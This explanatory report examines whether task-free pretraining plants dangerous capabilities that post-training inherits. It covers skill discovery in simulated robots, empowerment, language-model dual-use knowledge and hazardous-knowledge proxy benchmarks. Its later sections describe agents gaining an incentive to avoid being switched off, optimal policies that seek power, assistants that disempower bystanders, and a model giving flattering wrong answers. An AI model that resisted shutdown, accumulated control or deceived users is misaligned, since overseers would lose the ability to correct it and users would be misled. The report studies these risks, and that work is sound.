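# Does pretraining without a specific task plant dangerous capabilities that later training inherits?

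## What it means for pretraining to seed a dangerous capability

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in the training of most modern AI systems. A developer trains a neural network on an enormous and varied body of data, with an objective that isn't tied to a particular task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The developer then trains the same network for particular uses, such as answering questions, writing software or refusing certain requests. This saves work because the later stages build on what the network has already learned. If the network also learned how to make a virus or break into computers during pretraining, the later stages start from that too. Researchers disagree about how much this happens, and therefore about whether safety measures belong in pretraining or after it.

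### How developers train a model in stages

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the output was. For a text predictor, the loss on one word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was one in four, the loss is 2 bits; if it was close to one, the loss is close to zero. This procedure doesn't specify which facts or abilities the network should learn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, not what they learn.

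Reinforcement learning often has no correct answer to compare with, so it scores the results of actions instead. An agent in a *state* (the position of a robot's limbs, say) chooses an action according to its *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It then receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the network itself. A developer can therefore train a network on prediction first and then continue training the same weights with rewards.

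Pretraining a leading language model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces a *base model*, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. All later training is called *post-training*. It consists of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

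Developers often follow the main pretraining run with *mid-training*, also called annealing, a short phase on selected, higher-quality data. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats it as a separate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. The developers of Olmo 3, a fully documented open model, count it as part of building the base model, as this report does. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle. Mid-training is under 2 per cent of the total, but it is rich in mathematics, code and examples of following instructions, so "task-free" pretraining already favours some tasks near its end.

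Three task-free objectives matter for the question. In next-token prediction, a model learns to predict what comes next in a sequence, such as English prose or the letters of a genome. In skill discovery, an agent with no task reward learns a set of behaviours distinct enough that an observer could identify each one from the states the agent visits. In empowerment, an agent seeks states from which its actions can carry the most information into its future states, which roughly means states where it has the most control over what happens next.

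### Knowledge, skill and disposition

People use "dangerous capability" loosely for things that training may pass on in quite different ways, which causes a lot of confusion.

A laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus is *precise knowledge*. Few documents contain it, and a model not trained on them is unlikely to produce it.

Finding and exploiting a software flaw is a *composite skill* that requires familiarity with programming languages, patience over many steps, and the ability to form and test a hypothesis. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Its successor, Mythos Preview, produced 181 when the experiment was rerun. Anthropic had not explicitly trained for this ability,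 which its researchers attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. That explanation does not identify which training stage produced the improvements. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, saw the same ability grow in its own tests. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to do so and given network access.

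A tendency to deceive is a *disposition*, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, a model might be able to work out the right answer to a user's question but give a flattering wrong one because flattery has earned reward. It needs no rare document or special expertise to do this. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment, makes a similar distinction between the tasks a model can complete and the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them.

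Evidence about one of these may not apply to another. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which tests hazardous knowledge, that a model may know every fact relevant to a weapon and still lack the reasoning to put the facts in order. Similarly, a method that removes facts may not remove skills. A developer can delete the documents that contain a protocol, but there is no comparable set of documents to delete for hacking, because ordinary code supplies much of what a hacker needs. Rathi and Radford (2026) make the general point in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that some text improves an ability without containing any of the knowledge usually associated with that ability.

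A model's capability score is not a substitute for a measure of its disposition. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general quality, as measured by a popular public ranking, with how safely they behaved when they had the chance to use dangerous capabilities. The correlation was only about 0.10, so general quality barely predicted safe behavior. The comparison covers different models in use, so it cannot show whether pretraining or post-training set their tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also found that predictions of model performance improve when they account for tendencies as well as abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends that evaluators assess both, but notes that the methods for measuring either remain immature.

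O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that leaving dangerous biology out of pretraining gave durable protection, while leaving out toxic text did not. They speculate that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can be toxic or compliant without precise knowledge of anything. Whether or not they are right, a result about filtering biology is weak evidence about honesty until someone tests honesty.

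### Seeding as a counterfactual

Pretraining *seeded* a capability if a model pretrained without the relevant data or objective would need much more training afterward to acquire it. The comparison is necessary because pretraining shapes the weights that every ability of a finished model depends on, so it trivially contributes to all of them.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supply mathematics that comes close to this. Take a task T and a level of performance δ, such as 90 per cent of school mathematics problems solved. Let C(T, δ) be the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reaches that level with no model to help it, and let C(T, δ | θ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches it when it can call on a model with weights θ. The information that the model holds about the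 task is the difference:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

To measure seeding, we compare θ with a second model, θ₀, instead of with no model. The second model had the same training except for the suspect data or objective. The difference C(T, δ | θ₀) − C(T, δ | θ) is how much longer the route is from θ₀ than from θ.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to score at most 67.6 per cent on school mathematics starting from its pretrained weights, compared with 1.1 per cent starting from random weights. Without adaptation, none of the pretrained models scored above 29.6 per cent, but a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter version to 72.2 per cent. Pretraining made these scores achievable, but getting the best performance from a pretrained model often took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training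 then cut that length by several orders of magnitude.

These figures concern harmless tasks, and the formula has limits. Nobody can compute C exactly, so every measured program length is an upper bound. Program length also excludes the work of finding the program, so a short prompt counts as short even if it took a long search to find. The definition of seeding used here therefore counts later training, in examples, steps and computing power, because that is what a developer or an attacker must supply. There is also no natural threshold for "much more". Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose one for their own measure, and seeding is likewise best treated as a matter of degree.

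The comparison is also hard to make in practice, because it needs a second, otherwise matched pretraining run. This is expensive, so researchers can mostly make the comparison only with small models. They know which documents to leave out when testing for precise knowledge, but it is far less clear what they would have to leave out to pretrain a model without the ability to hack or deceive.

### The argument in four premises

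Those who want safety work moved into pretraining rely on a chain of claims that they seldom number. Rathi and Radford come close to stating it whole: large-scale pretraining confers capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", post-training draws them out in usable form, and removing them from a base model is extremely hard. Spelled out, the argument runs:

Premise 1: Task-free objectives acquire dangerous abilities along with useful ones.

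Premise 2: These abilities remain in the weights when the model's behaviour does not show them.

Premise 3: Later training reaches them far more cheaply than it could build them.

Premise 4: So preventing them during pretraining beats suppressing them afterwards.

Two examples give premise 1 some support. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents, picked up basic French from stray phrases in them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists Qwen3-Coder, a model meant for programming, at 25.7 per cent on a virology test where human experts score 22 per cent. With a margin of 8 points either way, the model is about level with the experts. A task-free objective that reliably yields the useful abilities without the dangerous ones would refute the premise. For skill discovery, finding that agents only ever learn trivial movements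 would be enough.

Premise 2 is about *latent capabilities*, which do not appear in ordinary use but emerge with a little prompting or training. Researchers look for them by *elicitation*, which means using prompts, repeated sampling or light training to reveal what a model can already do. Training can also teach new abilities, so a model that fails a chemistry test but passes it after fine-tuning on chemistry may have learned the material during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. A fair test gives the same fine-tuning to a model that was not pretrained on the material. If the two models improve at the same rate, pretraining left nothing useful in the weights and the premise fails for that ability.

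Even if a trace survives, it might save an attacker very little effort, so premise 3 needs its own evidence. The premise would be false if models without the relevant pretraining could reach dangerous performance with about the same further effort as models with it. This is a real possibility because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Pretraining contributes less to dangerous capabilities if reinforcement learning is building abilities that base models lack, but premise 3 holds if it is mostly making existing abilities easier to reach.

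Premise 4 does not follow from the other three. It compares prevention with suppression, and prevention could be the worse safeguard even if the other premises were true. There would be no reason to prefer prevention if a suppression method withstood as much hostile retraining, if prevention removed too much useful ability, or if a model regained what it missed as soon as someone pasted the missing text into its prompt. The answer may also depend on who holds the weights. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so its safeguards have to survive whatever users do to it, while a company that keeps its weights private can add monitoring and refuse access. Rathi and Radford recommend filtering as one safeguard among several.

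### Why researchers test harmless stand-ins

Almost nobody runs these experiments on real weapons knowledge. A public collection of it would help attackers, so Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, from four-choice questions about precursors to hazardous knowledge, closely related topics, and components that would be of little use alone. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the benchmark cost over $200,000 to build. Li and colleagues describe a version with 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, lists 3,668: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Scores from different papers may therefore be based on different sets of questions.

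Research on this subject often uses the biology part, WMDP-Bio, but a model can score well above chance on it without knowing any biology. Random guessing should score 25 per cent, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. That is close to the 50 per cent at which they judged their unfiltered model well enough trained to experiment on. They therefore used two stricter versions. One leaves out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in the other the model never sees the options side by side.

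Rathi and Radford chose a different stand-in, general medical knowledge, because their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was too small to show measurable skill at the dangerous tasks themselves but big enough to learn some medicine. They then tried to keep the model from learning medicine while still letting it learn biology, much as a developer might want to keep a model from learning weapons work while still letting it learn related science.

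A low WMDP score is fairly good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because the test covers facts and leaves out the handling of images, tools and long procedures that real biological work may require. It also doesn't measure whether a model would deceive anyone. Any conclusion about the target knowledge drawn from a proxy is an inference. Medicine fills many more ordinary web pages than weapons knowledge does, so the two may differ in how easily a model learns them and how thoroughly a filter can catch them. They may also differ in how much effort retraining takes. Any researcher can fine-tune on the papers behind WMDP-Bio, whereas O'Brien and colleagues expect that a genuinely hazardous training set would be substantially harder to put together.

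## What an agent learns when it has no reward: skill discovery and empowerment

Premise 1 is that agents pretrained on task-free objectives acquire dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Simulated robots are good for examining this because the objective fits on one line and the world can be small enough to work through by hand. They also don't learn from human writing, so anything a robot can do after pretraining comes from the objective and the simulator's physics.

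### How DIAYN turns recognisable behaviour into a reward

Much of the later work on skill discovery builds on DIAYN, a method Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) presented in *Diversity Is All You Need*. They define a *skill* as a policy with one extra input, a label z. The same network behaves one way when z is 1 and another when z is 2. The network is trained so that an observer who sees only the robot's state can tell which skill is running.

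Mutual information measures how well the observer can do. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about the label before seeing the state, which is log₂ N bits for N equally likely labels, and let H(Z|S) be the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Then:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

This is zero if all the skills visit the same states equally often, and it reaches log₂ N if the label can be identified from every state.

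Nobody can compute H(Z|S) exactly for a realistic robot, because it depends on the true probability of each label at every state. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train a second network, the *discriminator*, to estimate that probability. If q(z|s) is the estimate and p(z) is the probability of drawing label z in the first place, then:

I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

Here E is the average over labels and over the states that each skill visits. The two sides are equal when the discriminator is perfect, and otherwise the right-hand side is lower, so raising it guarantees at least that much mutual information. It also splits into one term per state, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use in place of a task reward:

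r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Training then repeats a short loop:

1. The program draws a label z, with every label equally likely, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. At each step the policy picks an action given the state and z, and the simulator returns the next state.
3. The discriminator estimates how probable z is given that state, and the agent receives r.
4. The learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that bring more r, and adjusts the discriminator to predict the label better.

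If skill 1 happens to drift slightly to the left early in training and skill 2 slightly to the right, the discriminator learns to distinguish them. Skill 1 then earns more reward in states further to the left, and the two skills move apart. This improves both networks' performance on their objectives, so training avoids the instability of methods that train two networks against each other.

The full objective also contains a small bonus for random actions. This bonus spreads the skills out, because a skill that acts randomly must stay far from the others to remain recognisable. The label probabilities stay fixed and equal throughout. When the researchers let the program learn these probabilities instead, as an earlier method did, it kept drawing the few skills that were already most distinct, and the effective number of skills fell about tenfold.

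### Why a harmful state earns full reward

Suppose a robot can reach three places in a building and stay in any of them: the charging dock, the loading bay and the fire exit, where it blocks the door. We ignore travel time and the bonus for random actions. If the robot learns one skill for each place, the discriminator always assigns probability 1 to the correct skill. Each step then earns log₂ 1 − log₂ ⅓ = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is also the mutual information.

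If the robot never goes to the fire exit, only two places are left, and two skills can carry at most 1 bit. DIAYN fixes the number of skills in advance, so with three skills, two must share a place. If they share the loading bay, the discriminator can give each a probability of only one half. Each then earns log₂ ½ − log₂ ⅓ = 0.58 bits a step, while the skill at the dock still earns 1.58, for an average of 0.92. Sending one of the two to block the fire exit brings all three back to 1.58.

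So the objective rewards the harmful skill simply because the fire exit is a distinct place. If we swapped the names of the loading bay and the fire exit, every number above would stay the same.

A developer who knows about the hazard can subtract a penalty for each step the robot spends at the exit. Learning the harmful skill raises the average reward by 0.67 bits, and the robot spends a third of its time at the exit, so the penalty must exceed 2 bits a step to make the skill not worth learning. This is more than the robot can earn in any single step.

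Another option is to change the discriminator's input. Eysenbach and colleagues note that it can take just part of the state, such as the position of a robot's centre of mass, which steers the skills towards differences in that part. A developer could use this to give the discriminator the same input for the exit and the bay. That would remove the extra reward for blocking the exit, but the robot would have no reason to prefer the bay and might still end up at the exit by chance.

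### How many harmful policies come ready-made

The robot in the example learns everything there is to learn because it has as many skills as places, but skill discovery does not do this in general. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) worked out what skill discovery by mutual information does and does not find in a world with finite sets of states S and actions A.

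A policy's state distribution ρ(s) is the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy that goes to the dock and stays there has a distribution close to (1, 0, 0). One that splits its time evenly between the dock and the bay has (½, ½, 0). If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's expected return is the sum of ρ(s)·r(s) over the states. The achievable distributions form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Because the return is linear in ρ, some corner always achieves the highest return, and every corner is the best choice for some reward.

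Their first result is that every skill that maximises mutual information lies at a corner, so it is optimal for some reward. That doesn't make the skill desirable, because the reward could be for something harmful, such as blocking a fire exit.

The second result is that, under a regularity condition, there are at most |S| distinct skills, where |S| is the number of states. The argument uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D(ρ₁‖ρ₂), which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. At the optimum, every learned skill lies at the same divergence from the average state distribution of all the skills. That average has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the common divergence adds one more unknown. Each skill supplies one equation, so |S| skills settle all the unknowns and a further skill would generally contradict them. The regularity condition rules out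 coincidences in which extra corners lie at exactly the same divergence. There can be fewer than |S| skills, as in one of the paper's three-state worlds, which yields only two.

The polytope, however, can have up to |A|^|S| corners. With 10 states and 4 actions, the agent learns 10 skills, while the polytope can have as many as 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 corners. Most policies that are optimal for some reward are therefore not among the learned skills, including most of the harmful ones and most of the useful ones.

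The third result concerns what happens when someone chooses a reward later. Let ρ be the state distribution that the agent starts from and ρ* the one it moves to after adapting to the reward. The cost of adapting is the return that ρ* still loses compared with the best policy, plus the divergence D(ρ*‖ρ) that the agent had to cover. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that:

min over ρ, max over r of [lost return + D(ρ*‖ρ)] = max I(S;Z)

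and that the best ρ is the average state distribution of the skills. In other words, skill discovery gives the best possible start against the worst reward that anyone could choose.

In the building with three places, the average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and adapting to any one place takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, which is therefore also the worst case. Someone who wants the robot to block the fire exit starts as close to the goal as someone who wants it to work in the loading bay. If the start instead gives the exit a share of 10 per cent and the other two places 45 per cent each, adapting to the exit takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and adapting to either of the others takes 1.15. This start is worse by the worst-case standard, but a developer who only ever wants the robot at the dock or in the bay would prefer it.

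In these results, the agent learns few harmful policies ready-made, which weakens premise 1. But it also acquires a general head start, which supports the premise because it helps the agent learn from harmful rewards as much as from useful ones.

The theorem idealises the adaptation step, a serious limitation noted in the paper. It assumes that the agent moves directly from one state distribution to another, whereas a real algorithm can only change network weights and has to discover by trial how each change affects the states it visits. In practice, the number of labels that researchers choose limits the number of skills more tightly than the theorem's bound does. A robot with 20 on/off sensors has over a million states, while the DIAYN experiments trained about 20 or 50 skills.

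Another line of theory keeps the data from pretraining instead of a set of skills, so later training isn't limited to a few ready-made policies. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues have an agent explore a finite world with no reward and record what happens. They prove that after a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, the records are enough to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward chosen afterwards, including a harmful one. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, the guarantee covers all of the million or so policies that assign one action to each state, with no further exploration. Pretraining here passes on knowledge of how the world responds to actions, which is hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. The guarantee applies to worlds small enough to explore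 thoroughly, so it doesn't carry over directly to a robot with cameras in an ordinary building.

### What simulated robots learn in practice

The evidence on whether DIAYN learns more than trivial movements is mixed. Eysenbach and colleagues tested it on three standard simulated bodies. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall on its nose. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive, and the four-legged ant learned to jump and walk in curves.

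They also ran an experiment that comes close to a direct test of seeding. For each body, they took the skill that happened to score highest on a benchmark task, such as running forwards, and continued training it with the task reward. For comparison, they trained an identical network from random weights. The pretrained network learned faster on all three bodies. The comparison counts only the training done with the task reward, as a test of seeding should.

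The ant is the most informative case. None of its skills made it run straight ahead, and none scored better than about 1,000, which an ant can get by doing nothing. Starting from the best of them still helped the ant learn the task faster. Pretraining had made the ability easier to learn without supplying it, much as the theory predicts.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, report that on the same ant DIAYN learned only to hold various postures on the spot. They used a continuous range of labels instead of the original's fixed list, which may account for the difference. Their explanation of the postures is still convincing. Mutual information depends on whether the observer can tell the skills apart, not on how far apart they are. If the discriminator can read the joint, eight postures that differ by a few degrees at that joint carry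 3 bits, the same as eight long walks in different directions, which are much harder to learn.

Their own method, LSD, rewards distance instead. It learns a map φ from states to a space of directions and gives each step the reward:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

where s′ is the next state and z is now a direction. The map must satisfy ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y, so it can't exaggerate small movements, and the only way to earn a large reward is to change the state by a large amount. LSD covered more of the state space than earlier methods in five environments. It can also reach goals without further training: the user names a target state, and the program picks the skill whose direction leads from the present state to the target. For abilities of this kind, the later training that premise 3 is about has shrunk to nothing.

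Later methods extend the idea. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) introduces CSD, which counts a change of state as larger if it is hard to achieve with the agent's current skills. This pushes the agent towards complex manipulation. METRA, from some of the same researchers, works from camera images. Exploration is still difficult, however. In *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that extra rewards for visiting unfamiliar states become less effective as environments grow more complex. Early skill discovery was partly safe because it was weak, and researchers are working to make it more capable.

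### Unsafe skills and how to prevent them

*Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) contains the clearest record of unsafe skills. The researchers simulated a two-armed robot handling a box on a table. They counted an episode as unsafe if the robot even once strained a joint close to its limit, moved a joint or hand too fast, met a contact force of 100 newtons or more, or pushed the box out of its own reach. When trained with LSD's reward and no safety rule, the robot learned skills that kept pushing the box out of reach and applied excessive force.

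The robot then used those skills for three tasks: turning the box to a target orientation, moving it to a target position, and doing both. A higher-level policy learned which skill to run at each moment, with a reward that depended only on how close the box was to its target. With the unconstrained skills, the share of safe episodes stayed near zero on all three tasks, although the robot learned faster than one that trained from scratch with a safety term.

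Their remedy is to constrain pretraining itself. Another network, the *safety critic*, estimates the probability that the robot will later reach an unsafe state. Training maximises mutual information subject to keeping this estimate below a chosen threshold, and the penalty grows for as long as the estimate is too high. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, as in the fire-exit example.

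The constrained skills remained safe in over 90 per cent of episodes when Kim and colleagues ran them in random sequences and for longer than in training. On the three tasks, the robot that used them was safer and learned faster than either alternative. The researchers suggest that the constraint helped by leaving fewer behaviours to search through. They acknowledge that the rule about keeping the box within reach carries information about the tasks, so purely general rules might speed up learning less.

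In this experiment, one pretraining run had a safety constraint and the other did not, and the same later training led to very different outcomes. This is good evidence that later training can inherit unsafe behaviour from a task-free stage. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, for two reasons. First, the later training adjusted only the choice among skills, so it had little opportunity to repair the unsafe skills or spoil the safe ones. Second, the robot with unconstrained skills had no safety term during task training, so the experiment did not test whether preventing unsafe skills in pretraining works better than adding a safety term later.

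A safety critic needs someone to list the unsafe states beforehand. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, replace the list with human judgement. During pretraining, a person sees pairs of short trajectories and picks the better one, a reward model learns from these choices, and the agent receives the learned reward on top of LSD's. They tested the method, HaSD, in a simulated circular room with four hazardous areas. After pretraining, a higher-level policy had to reach random goals with no information about the hazards:

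| Pretraining method | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSD, no feedback | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD, feedback during discovery | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with feedback, preferred behaviour first and diversity second | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN, no feedback | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD nearly halved the safety cost with almost no loss in success. The method with the lowest safety cost failed to reach almost a third of the goals, so preventing harm can reduce success if it limits the variety of skills. DIAYN did worst on both measures, which shows that a less capable agent isn't always safer. In a second test, though, LSD caused little harm with three of the more complicated bodies because it failed to learn relevant skills.

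The feedback in these experiments mostly came from a program standing in for a person. In a test with human feedback, the researchers made 1,400 choices themselves in about an hour and got similar but noisier results. The benefit depends on having enough feedback. With only 40 choices, the skills were about as well aligned as those learned by LSD, which received no feedback.

In the same group's next method, people label the behaviour they see, for example as "running" or "irrelevant", because comparing two trajectories becomes less informative as the kinds of behaviour increase. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) motivates the method partly by the risk of unsafe and unethical behaviour, but its experiments measure how relevant and varied the skills are, so it remains unclear whether labelling makes them safer. Work on physical robots also uses explicit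 constraints. The method in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) requires every skill to keep an estimated safety cost at or below zero, because a fall can break the machine.

All these remedies depend on someone recognising the harm, either in a list or on sight. That is feasible for falls and collisions, but it would be harder for a skill that causes harm only when combined with others, or only much later.

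### Empowerment and being switched off

Where skill discovery rewards a robot for reaching many distinguishable states, *empowerment* rewards it for being in a position from which it could reach them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. For a sequence of actions A and the state S′ that follows it, the empowerment of state s is:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over actions. Engineers call this quantity *channel capacity*, the most information a line can carry from sender to receiver. Here the actions are the messages sent, and the future state is the signal received.

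In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one state. The actions leave no uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information is just the entropy of S′. This entropy is greatest when every reachable state is equally likely, so an agent that can reach n different states has an empowerment of log₂ n. A robot in a corridor that can get to 4 places has 2 bits. With a key to 12 more places, it can get to 16 and has 4 bits. If someone switches it off, it can reach only one state and has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

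Empowerment measures how much control an agent's actions give it over its future states. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, although nobody deliberately gave it one, and a reason to obtain keys that let it reach more places. Random outcomes don't count as control. If a robot lands in one of 16 places at random regardless of its actions, its empowerment is zero.

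Eysenbach and colleagues note that DIAYN can be read as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills, but it treats being switched off differently. If only one skill powers the robot down and the episode continues, the discriminator can identify that skill perfectly from the resulting state, so the skill earns full reward. If every skill ends in that state, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and the reward is zero.

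When powering down ends the episode, whether the agent learns to avoid it depends on a constant in the reward, −log p(z), which is the same for every skill. With this term, the reward is never negative as long as the discriminator does at least as well as chance, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going. Without it, the reward is never positive, and the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible. The researchers kept the term partly to encourage the agent to stay alive. An apparent drive for self-preservation can thus come from a constant in the reward, and a developer can reverse it by deleting that constant.

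### Would a task reward produce the same tendency anyway?

Pretraining on empowerment adds less than it seems to if ordinary task rewards also make agents keep their options open. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that they do. Suppose a robot can either switch off or enter a room with three places, and it can stay in any one of them for good. If each of the four final states has a random value, switching off is best for a quarter of the possible rewards, so the optimal policy stays on for the other three-quarters. With 99 places in the room, it would stay on for 99 per cent.

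The theorems extend this counting to worlds with a suitable symmetry, where one choice leaves open a copy of everything the other does, and more. They assume a finite, fully observable world and a policy that is exactly optimal for its reward. The results about avoiding shutdown also assume an agent that values the distant future almost as much as the present. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to decision-makers that are not optimal.

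I don't

 think this counting carries over directly to real systems, because developers don't draw rewards at random. A reward for finishing a short errand and then shutting down is easy to write, and it is one of the minority that favour switching off. The theorems also bear on seeding in an unexpected way. If most long-term task rewards favour keeping options open, an agent could acquire the tendency during post-training with no help from pretraining, and by the counterfactual test pretraining would not have seeded it.

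Training an assistant to maximise a human user's empowerment can also cause harm. Some researchers take this approach because it helps people without requiring the assistant to guess their goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to a bystander when a user, a bystander and an assistant share a simulated room of five by five squares, with walls and movable boxes. It measures each person's influence as the mutual information between three steps of that person's actions and the resulting state. This differs slightly from channel capacity because it uses the actions people actually take instead of the best possible choice. The bystander counts as disempowered if this influence is lower than it would have been with an assistant acting at random.

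The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Disempowerment here means any loss of empowerment, however small, so these rates don't measure how severe the harm was.

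Assistants that inferred the user's goal and pursued it did no better, with rates of 49 to 96 per cent. The highest rate came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place. Assistants that maximised empowerment and had the same ability had the lowest rate of all, 27 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that freezing the bystander gained these assistants little because they calculated empowerment as if the bystander moved at random. Both objectives left the bystander out, so the harm isn't specific to the task-free one. When the researchers added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, the bystander often gained influence while the user earned less reward.

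Each of these assistants trained on a single objective throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a habit of gathering influence would survive later training on a task. Testing that would require two agents, one pretrained on empowerment and one not, followed by identical task training. The comparison would show whether the first agent still does more to keep its options open, and whether that behavior takes much longer to train away.

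## Why learning to predict text brings dangerous knowledge with it

A simulated robot learns only what it discovers by moving, whereas a language model learns from a record of what people already know, including what some of them know about weapons, fraud and breaking into computers. Its training objective doesn't distinguish that part of the record from the rest.

### What the loss rewards

A language model gives a text of T tokens a probability by multiplying its predictions for each token given the ones before it. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that product:

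L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs from 1 to T. On average over all texts, this loss equals the entropy of the text itself, which no model can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of text and the model's. Training can therefore only lower the divergence, and every regularity that the model has missed adds to it.

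Suppose a model gives the correct next word in a chemistry manual a probability of 1/16, and after learning some chemistry gives it 1/2. The loss on that word falls from 4 bits to 1, whether the manual is about fertiliser or explosives. These reductions add up across every page where the same knowledge helps, so a principle that helps on a million pages has far more influence on the weights than a recipe that appears on three.

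The same objective can teach tasks as well as facts. Radford, Wu and colleagues point out in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a translation exercise can be written as ordinary text, with an instruction followed by an English sentence and its French equivalent. Next-token training scores predictions of all of this text, whereas conventional training would score only the French sentence. But a model that predicted the whole text perfectly would also predict the French perfectly, so it would have to be able to translate. In their preliminary tests, large enough models learned tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

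GPT-2 was their larger test. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes its training as simply predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. When the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 produced something like a summary. Without that hint, its score fell by 6.4 points. The ability was real but poor, and the summaries barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article.

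### Dual use

Much of the knowledge a harmful task requires is also useful for harmless ones. Preventing memory errors and exploiting them both require understanding how a program stores its input and what happens when the input is too long. A microbiologist needs to know how to keep cultures alive whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. Harmful documents may be rare, but thousands of benign ones cover the prerequisites, and a model lowers its loss by learning from all of them.

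Unwanted passages also often appear inside otherwise benign pages, according to earlier work on data cleaning that Rathi and Radford cite. Deleting such a page removes the good text along with the bad, so they filter individual tokens instead.

I think dual use supports premise 1 more strongly for composite skills than for precise knowledge. A textbook explains why a virus needs a host cell, but a laboratory protocol also depends on details the textbook leaves out. A model can learn those details only if other training data reveals them.

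### Learning what no single document teaches

A model can pick up a skill from very little text, as GPT-2 did with translating French. Radford and colleagues had removed non-English pages from the training data, and a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in what remained, or one part in 4,000. Earlier research on translation without paired examples typically used about 500 times as much. Much of GPT-2's French came from quotations with a translation alongside. In one, a speaker says "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and then explains it in English.

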